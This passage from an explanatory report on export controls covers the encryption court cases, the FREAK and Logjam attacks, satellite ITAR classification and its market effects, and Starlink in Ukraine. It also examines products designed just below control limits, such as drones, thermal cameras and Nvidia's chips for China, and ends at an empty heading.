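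The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. Two weeks earlier the White House had announced the policy that became the January 2000 rule, which let authors post freely available source code without review if they told the bureau where to find it, and did not treat the posting as a knowing export to a forbidden country. The larger panel never decided the case, and the district court dismissed it in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether the export rules were valid. An AI developer cannot cite the Bernstein panel's opinion as binding law, and neither decision concerned model weights, which people cannot read the way they read source code.

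### The weak option after 2000

Export-grade encryption remained in software after the liberalization removed the legal reason for it. The designers of SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols behind secure (HTTPS) web connections, had included weak export modes in the 1990s. Many servers still accepted these modes fifteen years later so that very old browsers could connect.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. A browser and a server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a form of encryption. An attacker between them changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA into a request for the export version, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. Bugs in several browsers made them accept this key even though they had not asked for it. After factoring the key, the attacker can read and alter the traffic.

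Factoring an export key took about seven and a half hours on rented computers and cost $104, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker often had to do this only once per server, because most servers kept the same export key until they were restarted. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the key of the NSA's website for around $100. They could then insert content into the site, though they did not gain access to the agency's network.

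Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade RSA. On 3 March 2015, 36.7 percent of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted it, as did 26.3 percent of all HTTPS servers and 9.6 percent of those at the million most popular web addresses. A week later, the share among servers with trusted certificates had fallen to 6.5 percent. So many operators switched it off within days that few could have needed it. Adrian (2016) told a security conference, in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, that the share was 1.8 percent by March 2016.

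These shares overstate how many connections an attacker could have read, because the browser also had to have the bug. In a test of visitors to the Michigan group's website soon after the announcement, 18 percent of page loads came from vulnerable browsers. Adrian warned that this sample was biased, and some users had already installed fixes.

A second attack, Logjam, used the export version of Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. It exploited a flaw in the protocol, so even browsers that followed the standard correctly were vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues, 2015) reported that 8.4 percent of HTTPS sites among the top million accepted the weak version. About 92 percent of those sites used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of preparatory computing for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about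 70 seconds. Threatpost later reported that support for the weak version had fallen to about 1 percent of servers.

American users with the strong edition of a browser were also exposed, although the controls were never meant for them. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers drafted the third version of SSL in the mid-1990s. This seems right, because nobody would otherwise have designed a deliberately weak mode. But programmers introduced the browser bugs, and server operators kept the weak mode for fifteen years after the legal reason for it ended, because the industry habitually supported old software.

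### Pressure on researchers

The government had tried to control cryptography research well before the dispute over browsers. In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford University, including Martin Hellman, developed public-key encryption, which allows two people who have never met to communicate in secret. The NSA was no longer almost alone in researching cryptography.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society, to warn that presenting cryptography research at a conference could break export-control law, since foreigners might be in the audience. The National Research Council describes the warning as unofficial. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the presentation went ahead, but Hellman, a tenured professor, spoke in place of two graduate students because he could better withstand a long court case.

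The next dispute involved secrecy classification. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device. His application led the government to issue a secrecy order in 1978 that barred him from discussing the invention. The government later withdrew the order.

The NSA then asked for help from the American Council on Education, an association of universities. The association formed a study group, which in 1981 proposed a two-year trial in which authors would voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The National Research Council, which dates the start of the reviews to 1980, found them still in operation in 1996. The NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the reviews seemed to have had no long-term chilling effect on academic research.

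That finding deserves some weight, because academic cryptography grew quickly in those years and produced much of what companies later wanted to export. The number of requested changes deserves less, because it leaves out papers that authors toned down before submitting and any they decided not to write. Authors could also ignore the agency's advice, so they risked little by submitting a paper. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses before announcing them in December 2026.

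The NSA also tried to gain influence through funding. When the computer scientist Leonard Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation in 1980 for a grant that included work on cryptography, the NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified research in the field, which would have let it review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund such work, so researchers could still get money from outside the intelligence agencies. Companies had no such alternative because only the government could permit them to export, which may be why the controls had a much clearer effect on products than on papers.

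### Controls on hacking tools

Research came under pressure again in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers programs that evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections to take or change data, or to run an outsider's instructions. The members were mainly concerned about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

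The control on technology worried security researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed. They often prove a flaw is real by writing a program that exploits it, then explain the program to the company that made the faulty product. If that company is abroad, the explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. In May 2015 BIS proposed a rule that would have required a licence for such exports to every country except Canada. It abandoned that version after receiving hundreds of comments, many of them hostile.

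Other members had already put the entry into their own law. In September 2015 the organizer of a hacking contest in Tokyo announced that HP, which had sponsored the contest in the two previous years, had withdrawn because licences under the Wassenaar rules were difficult to obtain. Contestants demonstrated attacks on mobile phones, and HP bought the details and passed them to the manufacturers. The public account came from the organizer, and HP agreed in October to sell the division that ran the contest, so export control may not have been the only reason. If it was the main reason, the rule discouraged reporting flaws to the manufacturers who could fix them.

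In December 2017, Wassenaar members narrowed the entry by exempting technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it) and "cyber incident response" (helping the victim of an attack). BIS included both exemptions when it adopted the controls in October 2021. The intrusion-software entry therefore doesn't cover a researcher in Ohio who explains a flaw to a German manufacturer so that it can be fixed. A company that sells attack tools may still need a licence.

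## What did arms classification do to satellite companies?

In March 1999, a new law put every commercial satellite on the Munitions List, however modest its performance. American satellite makers therefore couldn't avoid the controls by making a less capable product, as software companies could satisfy the encryption rules by shortening a key. They had to apply for licences or give up foreign customers. Some foreign competitors escaped the American rules by leaving American parts out of their satellites.

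### A rocket crash and a new law

From 1976, the United States generally controlled commercial satellites as weapons, according to Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's export-control list to reduce the burden on industry. In February of that year, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite made by the American company Loral, had crashed just after launch.

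An insurance broker wanted an explanation of the failure before it would help insure another launch, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee. It included engineers from Loral and from Hughes, another American satellite maker, but no US officials. The engineers disputed China's account of the failure, named two other possible causes and recommended more tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reproduces the later account of a US House committee under Christopher Cox. According to that account, the Department of Defense believed that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause, and concluded that Loral and Hughes had performed a "defense service" without a licence. Both companies paid heavy fines.

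The offence was what the engineers told the Chinese about the rocket, not the satellite itself, because knowledge used to fix a satellite launcher can also improve a ballistic missile. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) notes that the violations happened during the failure reviews, when no American monitors were present, and not while the companies were fitting satellites to rockets.

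Congress nevertheless reclassified the satellites in a law passed in October 1998, before the Cox committee published its report. The change took effect on 15 March 1999. The law covered satellites and all related parts, and it took away the President's power to move them off the Munitions List again. They were the only dual-use items required by law to stay on the list. For launches in most countries outside NATO, companies also had to pay the Defense Department to monitor their technical discussions with the launch provider. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that by December 2000 some of the law's strongest supporters conceded that Congress might have gone too far.

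### What companies told the government

For the Air Force study, BIS sent a compulsory questionnaire to 274 space companies and business units in 2007 and received 202 replies. Officials refused only about 1 percent of the companies' ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006. The companies still blamed the licensing process for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over those four years. That was about 1 percent of the industry's total revenue, but Hoffner calculated that it was 17 percent of its foreign sales.

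Licensing delays hurt satellite companies more than refusals did. An American company needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before it could discuss a design with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. Compliance cost the large prime contractors roughly 1 percent of their foreign sales, but it cost small suppliers of simpler parts and materials between 6 and 8 percent. Sixteen percent of companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future.

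These losses are the companies' own estimates, and companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to estimate high. But the $2.35 billion leaves out contracts that companies never pursued. The industry as a whole was doing well, mainly because of customers at home. Its sales grew by 44 percent between 2003 and 2006, and no company reported laying off workers because of export controls.

BIS later ran a much larger survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) draws on 3,780 organizations, of which 995 used the export-control system for space products. The responses most relevant to AI developers concern what organizations stopped doing:

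| Response to export controls | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Avoided exporting space products or services subject to the ITAR | 336 |
| Changed their spending on space research and development | 100 |
| Abandoned or altered a space business line | 83 |
| Moved space production or research abroad | 19 |

One company dropped a joint project with a British firm because it expected the finished product to fall under the ITAR. Another offered customers substitutes that the State Department had already placed under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. A third refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier. The buyer had said that the magnets were not controlled, but the seller found the rules too hard to understand.

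The harm to research was clearer than it had been in cryptography. Among organizations that used the export-control system, 28 percent of universities had changed their research spending, compared with 9 percent of companies. BIS thought this was probably because universities depend on foreign students and professors, whose presence in the laboratory makes the deemed-export rules apply there.

All of these organizations restricted what they made or whom they sold to. None of the comments BIS published describes hiding a product's capabilities from officials. But few companies would admit to that in a compulsory survey from an export-control agency, so the lack of such comments is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

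Much of the licensing appears to have achieved nothing. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and refused or returned only 0.3 percent. The Departments of Defense and State concluded in 2012 that treating ordinary satellites as weapons brought little security benefit, because foreign companies sold equivalents. They also found that when foreign manufacturers stopped buying American parts, the US government learned less about the space capabilities that other countries were developing.

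### Conflicting market shares

Campaigners for reform often pointed to a collapse in the American share of the satellite market, but they disagreed widely about its size. *Satellite Export Control Rules are Damaging Space Industrial Base*, from the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a trade body, gave the most dramatic figures. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York, reported a similar fall, from 75 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, citing an AIA report. The Space Review's 2006 essay *The effects of export control on the space industry* gives a smaller decline but no source for it.

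Other figures are easier to trace. The Air Force Research Laboratory took revenue figures from the Satellite Industry Association, another trade body, and launch counts from the Federal Aviation Administration. Mowry (2000) counted contracts in *A Strangled Industry*, and Flight International published the Satellite Industry Association's comparison of orders.

| What the figure measures | US share before | US share after | Source |
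|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Mowry |
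| Business in communications satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) | Flight International |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing, basis not given | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) | The Space Review |
| Commercial satellites | 73% (before the law) | 27% (after the law) | AIA |

Most large communications satellites of the period were in geostationary orbit, which keeps a satellite above one point on the equator. American companies also built hundreds of smaller satellites in the late 1990s for low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. Those smaller satellites inflated the 84 percent figure, so the geostationary count is a fairer comparison. By that count, the fall was 10 percentage points, less than a quarter of what AIA reported.

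A new law affects satellite orders sooner than launches, but there are few orders. European manufacturers won 16 in 2000 and American ones 13, so three orders could move the American share by about 10 points. Figures from the same association can also differ. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) cites the Satellite Industry Association for an American share of 61 percent in 2000, but the association's revenue figures in the Air Force study give a share of about 52 percent.

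The law also came just before a slump in telecommunications. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another American company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. European governments were investing directly in their satellite makers, and many satellite operators belonged partly to governments that preferred domestic suppliers. Via Satellite (2008) also blamed American companies for sending work overseas.

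Hoffner raises a more basic problem with the comparison. Manufacturers record a satellite's revenue when it launches, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites that customers had ordered under the ITAR, before the move to Commerce. Hoffner adds that the American share had almost recovered by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the Munitions List. This recovery is good evidence against a permanent collapse, but it does not show that foreign customers had returned. The revenue series includes government satellites, so American military orders alone could have raised the share.

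Individual contracts are better evidence of the law's effect. According to The Space Review, the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European manufacturer Astrium in 2003 instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium for a satellite after tiring of ITAR paperwork. By 2006, no Chinese operator had ordered a satellite subject to American export rules since the law changed. Satellite executives estimated that American companies had also declined to bid for three to six contracts outside China because they expected licensing trouble. American manufacturers probably lost a noticeable number of sales because of the law, but the number can't be determined from market-share figures.

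### The "ITAR-free" satellite

The ITAR have no allowance for small amounts of American content. A European manufacturer would therefore gain nothing by removing most of its controlled American parts, so it had a reason to remove them all.

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. The main attraction was that these satellites could launch on China's Long March rockets. A satellite with ITAR-controlled parts needed a waiver from the President to do so, and no President had granted one for a satellite licensed under the 1999 rules. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite launched on a Chinese rocket on 12 April 2005.

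The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, and presents the company as the main beneficiary of American policy. ITAR-free satellites could explain part of that increase only if the share counts orders rather than revenue at launch, because none had flown by then.

Arms classification also affected parts makers. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the designers of one star tracker, a sensor that uses the stars to work out which way a spacecraft is pointing, replaced its American components with French ones. Some American companies told BIS that the European Space Agency had paid to develop such alternatives. Rick Fleeter, who founded an American small-satellite company, told Via Satellite that nobody abroad would have developed their own star trackers or radios if the United States had been a more open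 supplier. He probably overstates the effect, since Europe and China also had military and economic reasons to build up their space industries.

Companies operating in America also tried to avoid the ITAR. One with a foreign parent developed a circuit outside the United States so that the ITAR would not apply to its French product, and another set up research facilities abroad to look into ITAR-free products. The "ITAR-free" label was a form of marketing, but it described where a satellite's parts came from, and buyers still learned what the satellite could do.

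### Aeroflex and the wrong list

Hoffner reports that State Department investigators found ITAR-controlled parts in the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of the satellites labelled ITAR-free. Several American suppliers had sold parts to Thales Alenia without the necessary licences. One was Aeroflex, a New York maker of radiation-resistant electronics. By 2013 Thales Alenia had given up its ITAR-free line.

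In August 2013 the State Department (2013) announced a settlement with Aeroflex. According to the department's statement, quoted in PJ Media's *Contractor Fined $8M for Decade Worth of Arms Export Violations* (2013), Aeroflex's business units had disclosed hundreds of violations over many years. Most were unauthorized exports that happened because the company failed to work out which department controlled the products. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty, but the department would suspend half if the company spent that money on approved compliance measures. Law360's *Aeroflex Case Highlights Export Compliance Challenges* reports that Aeroflex neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

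SpaceNews reports that some of Aeroflex's American customers exported parts without permission because Aeroflex had mistakenly told them that the parts were not under the ITAR. Aeroflex had relied on guidance from the Commerce Department, although only the State Department can decide whether something belongs on the Munitions List.

Aeroflex had a motive to choose the wrong list, because a manufacturer that wanted to advertise an ITAR-free satellite could not use a part that came with an ITAR licence. But the public record does not show that anyone at Aeroflex misclassified parts on purpose. The State Department alleged a "systemic" failure to determine jurisdiction, which is different from a plan to evade it. The law firm BakerHostetler's *State Department Consent Agreements with Aeroflex, Inc. and Meggitt-USA, Inc.* treated the case as one of weak compliance. Aeroflex also reported the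 violations itself, which Export Law Blog noted in its headline, *Voluntary Disclosure to DDTC Leads to $8 Million Fine* (2013).

Aeroflex may have been right about some parts. Export Law Blog accepted the department's case for parts that Aeroflex had programmed specifically for the Spacebus 4000. For most of the others, it saw no evidence that Aeroflex had designed them for space, except that customers had used them there.

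Another chipmaker, Intersil, settled a similar case in June 2014. FreightWaves' *Intersil settles charges of export violations* reports a $6 million penalty, plus up to $4 million of spending on compliance, for allegedly treating thousands of radiation-resistant circuits as under Commerce Department control. The State Department said that Intersil should have known better, but SpaceNews reports that in the same agreement the department acknowledged that it expected some of the circuits to move to Commerce soon. The two companies may have made the same mistake because the Commerce classification was more convenient, but it is equally possible that the boundary was hard to determine.

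### What the reform changed

In early 2013, Congress gave the President back the power to reclassify satellites, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. Commercial communications satellites, less powerful imaging satellites and most of their parts moved to the Commerce list under ECCN 9A515 and related entries. Satellites with military or intelligence functions, high-performance imaging satellites and a few critical components stayed on the Munitions List.

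Exporters could now send many satellite items to close allies without an individual licence, under an exception that covered 13 of the industry's top 20 foreign markets. Companies could also apply to BIS for free and without a purchase order, whereas the ITAR required them to pay a registration fee before applying.

Moving satellites to the EAR hardly changed the rules for China, because Congress required a policy of denial for satellite exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The EAR's 25 percent allowance for American content also does not apply to satellites going to countries under a US arms embargo. A European satellite with one specially designed American connector therefore still needs a US licence to go to China, and officials will presumably refuse it.

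Hoffner argues that keeping the ban on China made the reform politically possible, and that falling government space budgets gave officials another reason to help commercial exporters. Almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by then, although supporters of changing the law had often cited them.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, had to deal with soldiers using its civilian product in combat. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it began supplying Ukraine with terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Ukrainian military came to depend on the terminals for communications and also used them with drones.

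On 8 February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized". Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Shotwell as saying that Ukraine had used the service in ways that were "not part of any agreement". Shotwell told journalists afterwards that there were things SpaceX could do to limit the use of Starlink with drones, "and have done", according to Mezha.Media. Roulette (2023) reported for Reuters, in *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*, that the aim was to stop Ukraine's military from controlling drones through Starlink.

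Starlink's terms of service give a possible legal reason. They say that the product is "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry" (Duffy 2023, *SpaceX never intended Starlink internet to be 'weaponized' in Ukraine, says COO*). The same clause says that custom modifications for military users or purposes may bring the equipment under the ITAR or the EAR, so that its export, support or use abroad would need US authorization. SpaceX sells the same terminals to households in dozens of countries, and it would lose a great deal if the State Department regarded them as weapons. If its engineers helped a foreign army fit terminals to armed drones, they could also be performing a defense service, as engineers at Loral and Hughes did.

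The clause shows that SpaceX had thought about the ITAR, but not that the ITAR led to the limits in Ukraine, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. The warning concerns modified equipment, and a standard terminal does not become a defense article just because a soldier uses it. The US government was itself arming Ukraine, so SpaceX could probably have obtained a licence if it needed one.

SpaceX's leaders gave reasons other than export control for limiting Ukraine's military use of Starlink. Shotwell referred to the contract, which *SpaceX says it blocked Ukraine from using Starlink with military drones* (2023) describes as covering humanitarian purposes, such as internet access for hospitals, banks and families. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had already said that SpaceX would not allow Starlink to guide long-range drone strikes. A few days after Shotwell spoke, he wrote that the company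 would not enable an escalation that could lead to a third world war.

Money and reputation may also have mattered. A case study from Harvard's Belfer Center describes how SpaceX pressed the US government to pay more of Starlink's costs in Ukraine, while the company and Musk benefited from their image as wartime heroes. The limits put that image at risk, and Fortune (2023) reported puzzlement and some anger among Ukrainians. A general objection to military use is a less convincing explanation. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) pointed out that the US Army was using Starlink in experiments meant to help it fire on targets faster.

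Direct statements support escalation and the contract as motives, while the only evidence for fear of the ITAR is a standard clause and an inference about SpaceX's interests. That fear may have added to the other motives, particularly since a company has little reason to announce that its product is close to being a weapon.

SpaceX continued to do military work. In December 2022, two months before Shotwell's remarks, it had announced Starshield, a separate line of satellites and services for governments, with stronger encryption and room for customers' own instruments. Musk later said that Starlink should remain a civilian network and that Starshield would serve the military under US government control. A separate line lets SpaceX add military features without changing the terminals it sells to the public, much as some AI developers now offer separate versions of a model to different customers.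 The separation would help keep Starlink off the Munitions List, but military buyers who need to protect secrets would have wanted a separate system anyway.

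## Do companies design products to stay below a control threshold?

SpaceX dealt with military demand by selling a separate product. Makers of drones, cameras and chips can often do something simpler and design a product to stay just below the control limit, because many of the limits that apply to them are published numbers. A product's specification sheet can show whether it falls just below a limit, but not always why the company designed it that way.

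### Missiles, drones and their parts

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement from 1987 that now has 35 member countries, sets the best-known limits. Members have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. They decide case by case whether to export those that can fly 300 km only with a lighter load.

Some missiles are so close to these limits that chance is an implausible explanation. Russia advertises its export missile, the Iskander-E, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia gave their joint BrahMos missile a range of 290 km, then extended it to more than 400 km after India joined the regime in 2016.

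General Atomics' Predator XP is a restricted product but a poor example of threshold design, although people often mention it as a similar case among drones. The American company built this unarmed version of its Predator only for export. It can stay in the air for 35 hours, so it flies much farther than 300 km, but it carries only about 150 kg. However, the armed Predator was also under the 500 kg payload limit. By the US Air Force's figures, it weighed 512 kg empty and could take off at 1,020 kg, which left 508 kg for fuel and payload together. A 500 kg payload would have left only 8 kg for fuel. The XP was probably easier to export because it had no weapon mounts.

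Governments also change limits to suit products. In July 2020 the United States decided to stop presuming that it would refuse exports of drones that fly slower than 800 km/h. General Atomics' larger Reaper flies well below that speed, so it became easier to export without any change to its design.

Civilian drones have their own entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 9A012. It covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and those that can fly for 30 minutes to an hour if they can take off and remain stable in gusts of at least 46.3 km/h. The table compares these and other limits with products on sale.

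| Product | Limit | Product's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E missile | 300 km with 500 kg | 280 km with 480 kg |
| Predator XP drone | 300 km with 500 kg | Far more than 300 km, with about 150 kg |
| DJI Matrice 400 drone | 1 hour, or 30 minutes in gusts of 46.3 km/h | 59 minutes; winds up to 43.2 km/h |
| FLIR Lepton thermal camera | More than 9 frames a second | 8.7 frames a second |
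| u-blox M8 satellite-navigation receiver | 515 metres a second (1,000 knots) | 500 metres a second |

The Matrice 400, which the Chinese company DJI launched in 2025, flies for 59 minutes, one minute below the one-hour limit. A single product this close to the limit is only weak evidence that companies design to stay below it. The Matrice 400's predecessor flew for 55 minutes, and adding four minutes is an ordinary improvement. The wind figures are also not quite comparable, since DJI gives a wind speed and the rule refers to gusts.

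The evidence is much better for thermal cameras, which form images from heat. Under US rules, many uncooled cameras that run at nine frames a second or less can be exported to most destinations without a licence. That rate is enough to find a draughty window, but makes it hard to follow a fast target. FLIR, an American manufacturer, sells some of its camera cores in both a fast version and one limited to nine frames a second. Its Lepton module transmits about 26 frames a second, but only every third frame is new, so the user gets about nine new images a second. Like the makers of export browsers in the 1990s, FLIR restricted what customers could use, although its hardware was capable of more.

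Satellite-navigation receivers show that companies sometimes restrict a product more than the law requires. Under the older American rule, a receiver was a military item if it worked both above 60,000 feet (about 18,000 metres) and at 1,000 knots or more. Later rules changed the speed to 600 metres a second. Some makers programmed their receivers to stop giving a position when *either* figure was exceeded, so a weather balloon at 25,000 metres could lose its position even though it was moving far slower than 1,000 knots. The u-blox receiver has a speed limit near the old threshold but works up to 50,000 metres.

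### DJI's civilian drones

DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, has tried to avoid a military reputation mainly through what it tells customers and whom it sells to. It has long insisted that its products are for civilians and opposes attaching weapons to them. The Russian and Ukrainian armies nevertheless used its small drones in large numbers during the war in Ukraine.

On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. A spokesperson told Reuters that the aim was "to help ensure no-one uses our drones in combat". DJI also cited a review of its compliance with different countries' laws, so export control may have contributed to the decision. The suspension made the drones harder to buy directly, but intermediaries kept supplying both sides.

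DJI's civilian label did little to persuade the US government, since officials can see how soldiers use a product whatever a company calls it. The Pentagon put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, and DJI sued to be removed. In September 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing, partly because DJI's technology has substantial military uses, regardless of the company's policies on them.

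DJI also had to correct a statement about its technology. Its AeroScope receiver, which police forces and airports bought, could detect a nearby DJI drone and locate its pilot. In March 2022, when Ukraine's government feared that Russia was using AeroScope to find Ukrainian operators, DJI told The Verge, a technology news site, that the drones' signals were encrypted. Security researchers disputed this, and in late April DJI admitted that they were not. Anyone with suitable radio equipment could therefore read a pilot's position without buying an AeroScope.

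DJI's false claim about encryption made its drones seem safer for their operators than they were. It is not good evidence that DJI was hiding a capability from export-control officials, because encryption usually attracts export controls and a company worried about them would have had little reason to invent it. A mistake inside the company or a wish to reassure customers would explain the claim better. It took outside researchers with access to the product to get the claim corrected.

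On 1 September 2023, China introduced its own drone controls, which covered certain engines, infrared cameras, radios and anti-drone equipment. A temporary control, set to last two years, also covered some drones that could fly for at least 30 minutes and weighed more than 7 kg at take-off or more than 4 kg empty, if they had features such as a device for dropping cargo. DJI's Mavic 3, one of the drones that soldiers used most, weighs about 0.9 kg, so it was too light for the temporary control to apply.

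Beijing therefore also barred exporters from sending any civilian drone abroad if they knew it was for military purposes. In September 2024 it dropped the temporary weight limits but kept this ban. Manufacturers cannot design around the ban, as they could a weight limit by making a drone lighter, because it depends on what the buyer does with the drone.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used to train AI models, gives the clearest examples of products designed to stay below a control threshold. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, and BIS publishes the formulas it applies to them.

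BIS's October 2022 rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met or exceeded both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each value. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, and BIS had evidently set them with that chip in mind. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

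Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but had a slower link between chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the link on its next chip, the H100, to produce the H800. Nvidia told journalists that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can partly compensate by having the chips exchange less data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

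In October 2023 BIS removed the link speed from the test. The customs law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported BIS's explanation that the new rules reinforced the old ones by closing loopholes. The score for arithmetic speed, now called total processing performance (TPP), remained. BIS added a measure of how much performance a maker fits into a given area of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres.

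A data-centre chip now needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower tier, with somewhat lighter requirements, covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link, gigabytes a second | Performance density | Limit that it stays below |
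|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | None |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 600 for the link (2022) |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | None |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | 600 for the link (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density (2023) |
| L20 | 1,912 | No special link | 3.1 | 3.2 for density (2023) |
| L2 | 1,544 | No special link | 5.2 | 1,600 for TPP (2023) |

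The H20, L20 and L2 came after the 2023 rule, and each is within 4 percent of a limit. The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card, had a TPP about 2 percent below 4,800, the limit for chips not sold for data centres. Four results just below three different TPP limits and a density limit are too many to be a coincidence.

The H20 also shows how a company can lower the measured quantity while keeping much of what customers want. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but with many of the processing units switched off. The inactive area still counts in the density formula, so the density falls. The H20's memory can supply 4 terabytes of data a second, compared with 3.35 for the main version of the H100. A chip running a finished model must keep reading the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore much weaker than the H100 for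 training models but still good for running them.

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to allow AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, when it told the company by letter that the chip needed a licence. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. A company that builds exactly to a published limit risks having the limit change after it has made the product.

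The Trump administration then relaxed the policy. In August 2025 it agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Under a rule issued the following January (Federal Register, 2026), BIS would consider applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, was well within both limits, which were evidently set to fit existing chips. The rule also capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. It required a qualified outside laboratory to test every shipment before it left the country, so BIS did not have to rely on the manufacturer's specification sheet.

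Chinese companies could also try to use more powerful chips outside China. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that licence requirements from 2023 still applied to firms with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they received the chips. It was unclear whether these requirements stopped such firms from renting chips that another company owned.

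BIS (2026) addressed such rentals with a rule, effective 19 November 2026, meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This equals the combined rating of about 760 H200s. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

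BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and work as one, to prevent operators from staying under 12 million by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several small sites. But operators can design their buildings and the networks between them to fall outside that definition, just as companies can design chips to stay below a threshold. Morrison Foerster has already advised companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

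### The line at 10²⁶ operations

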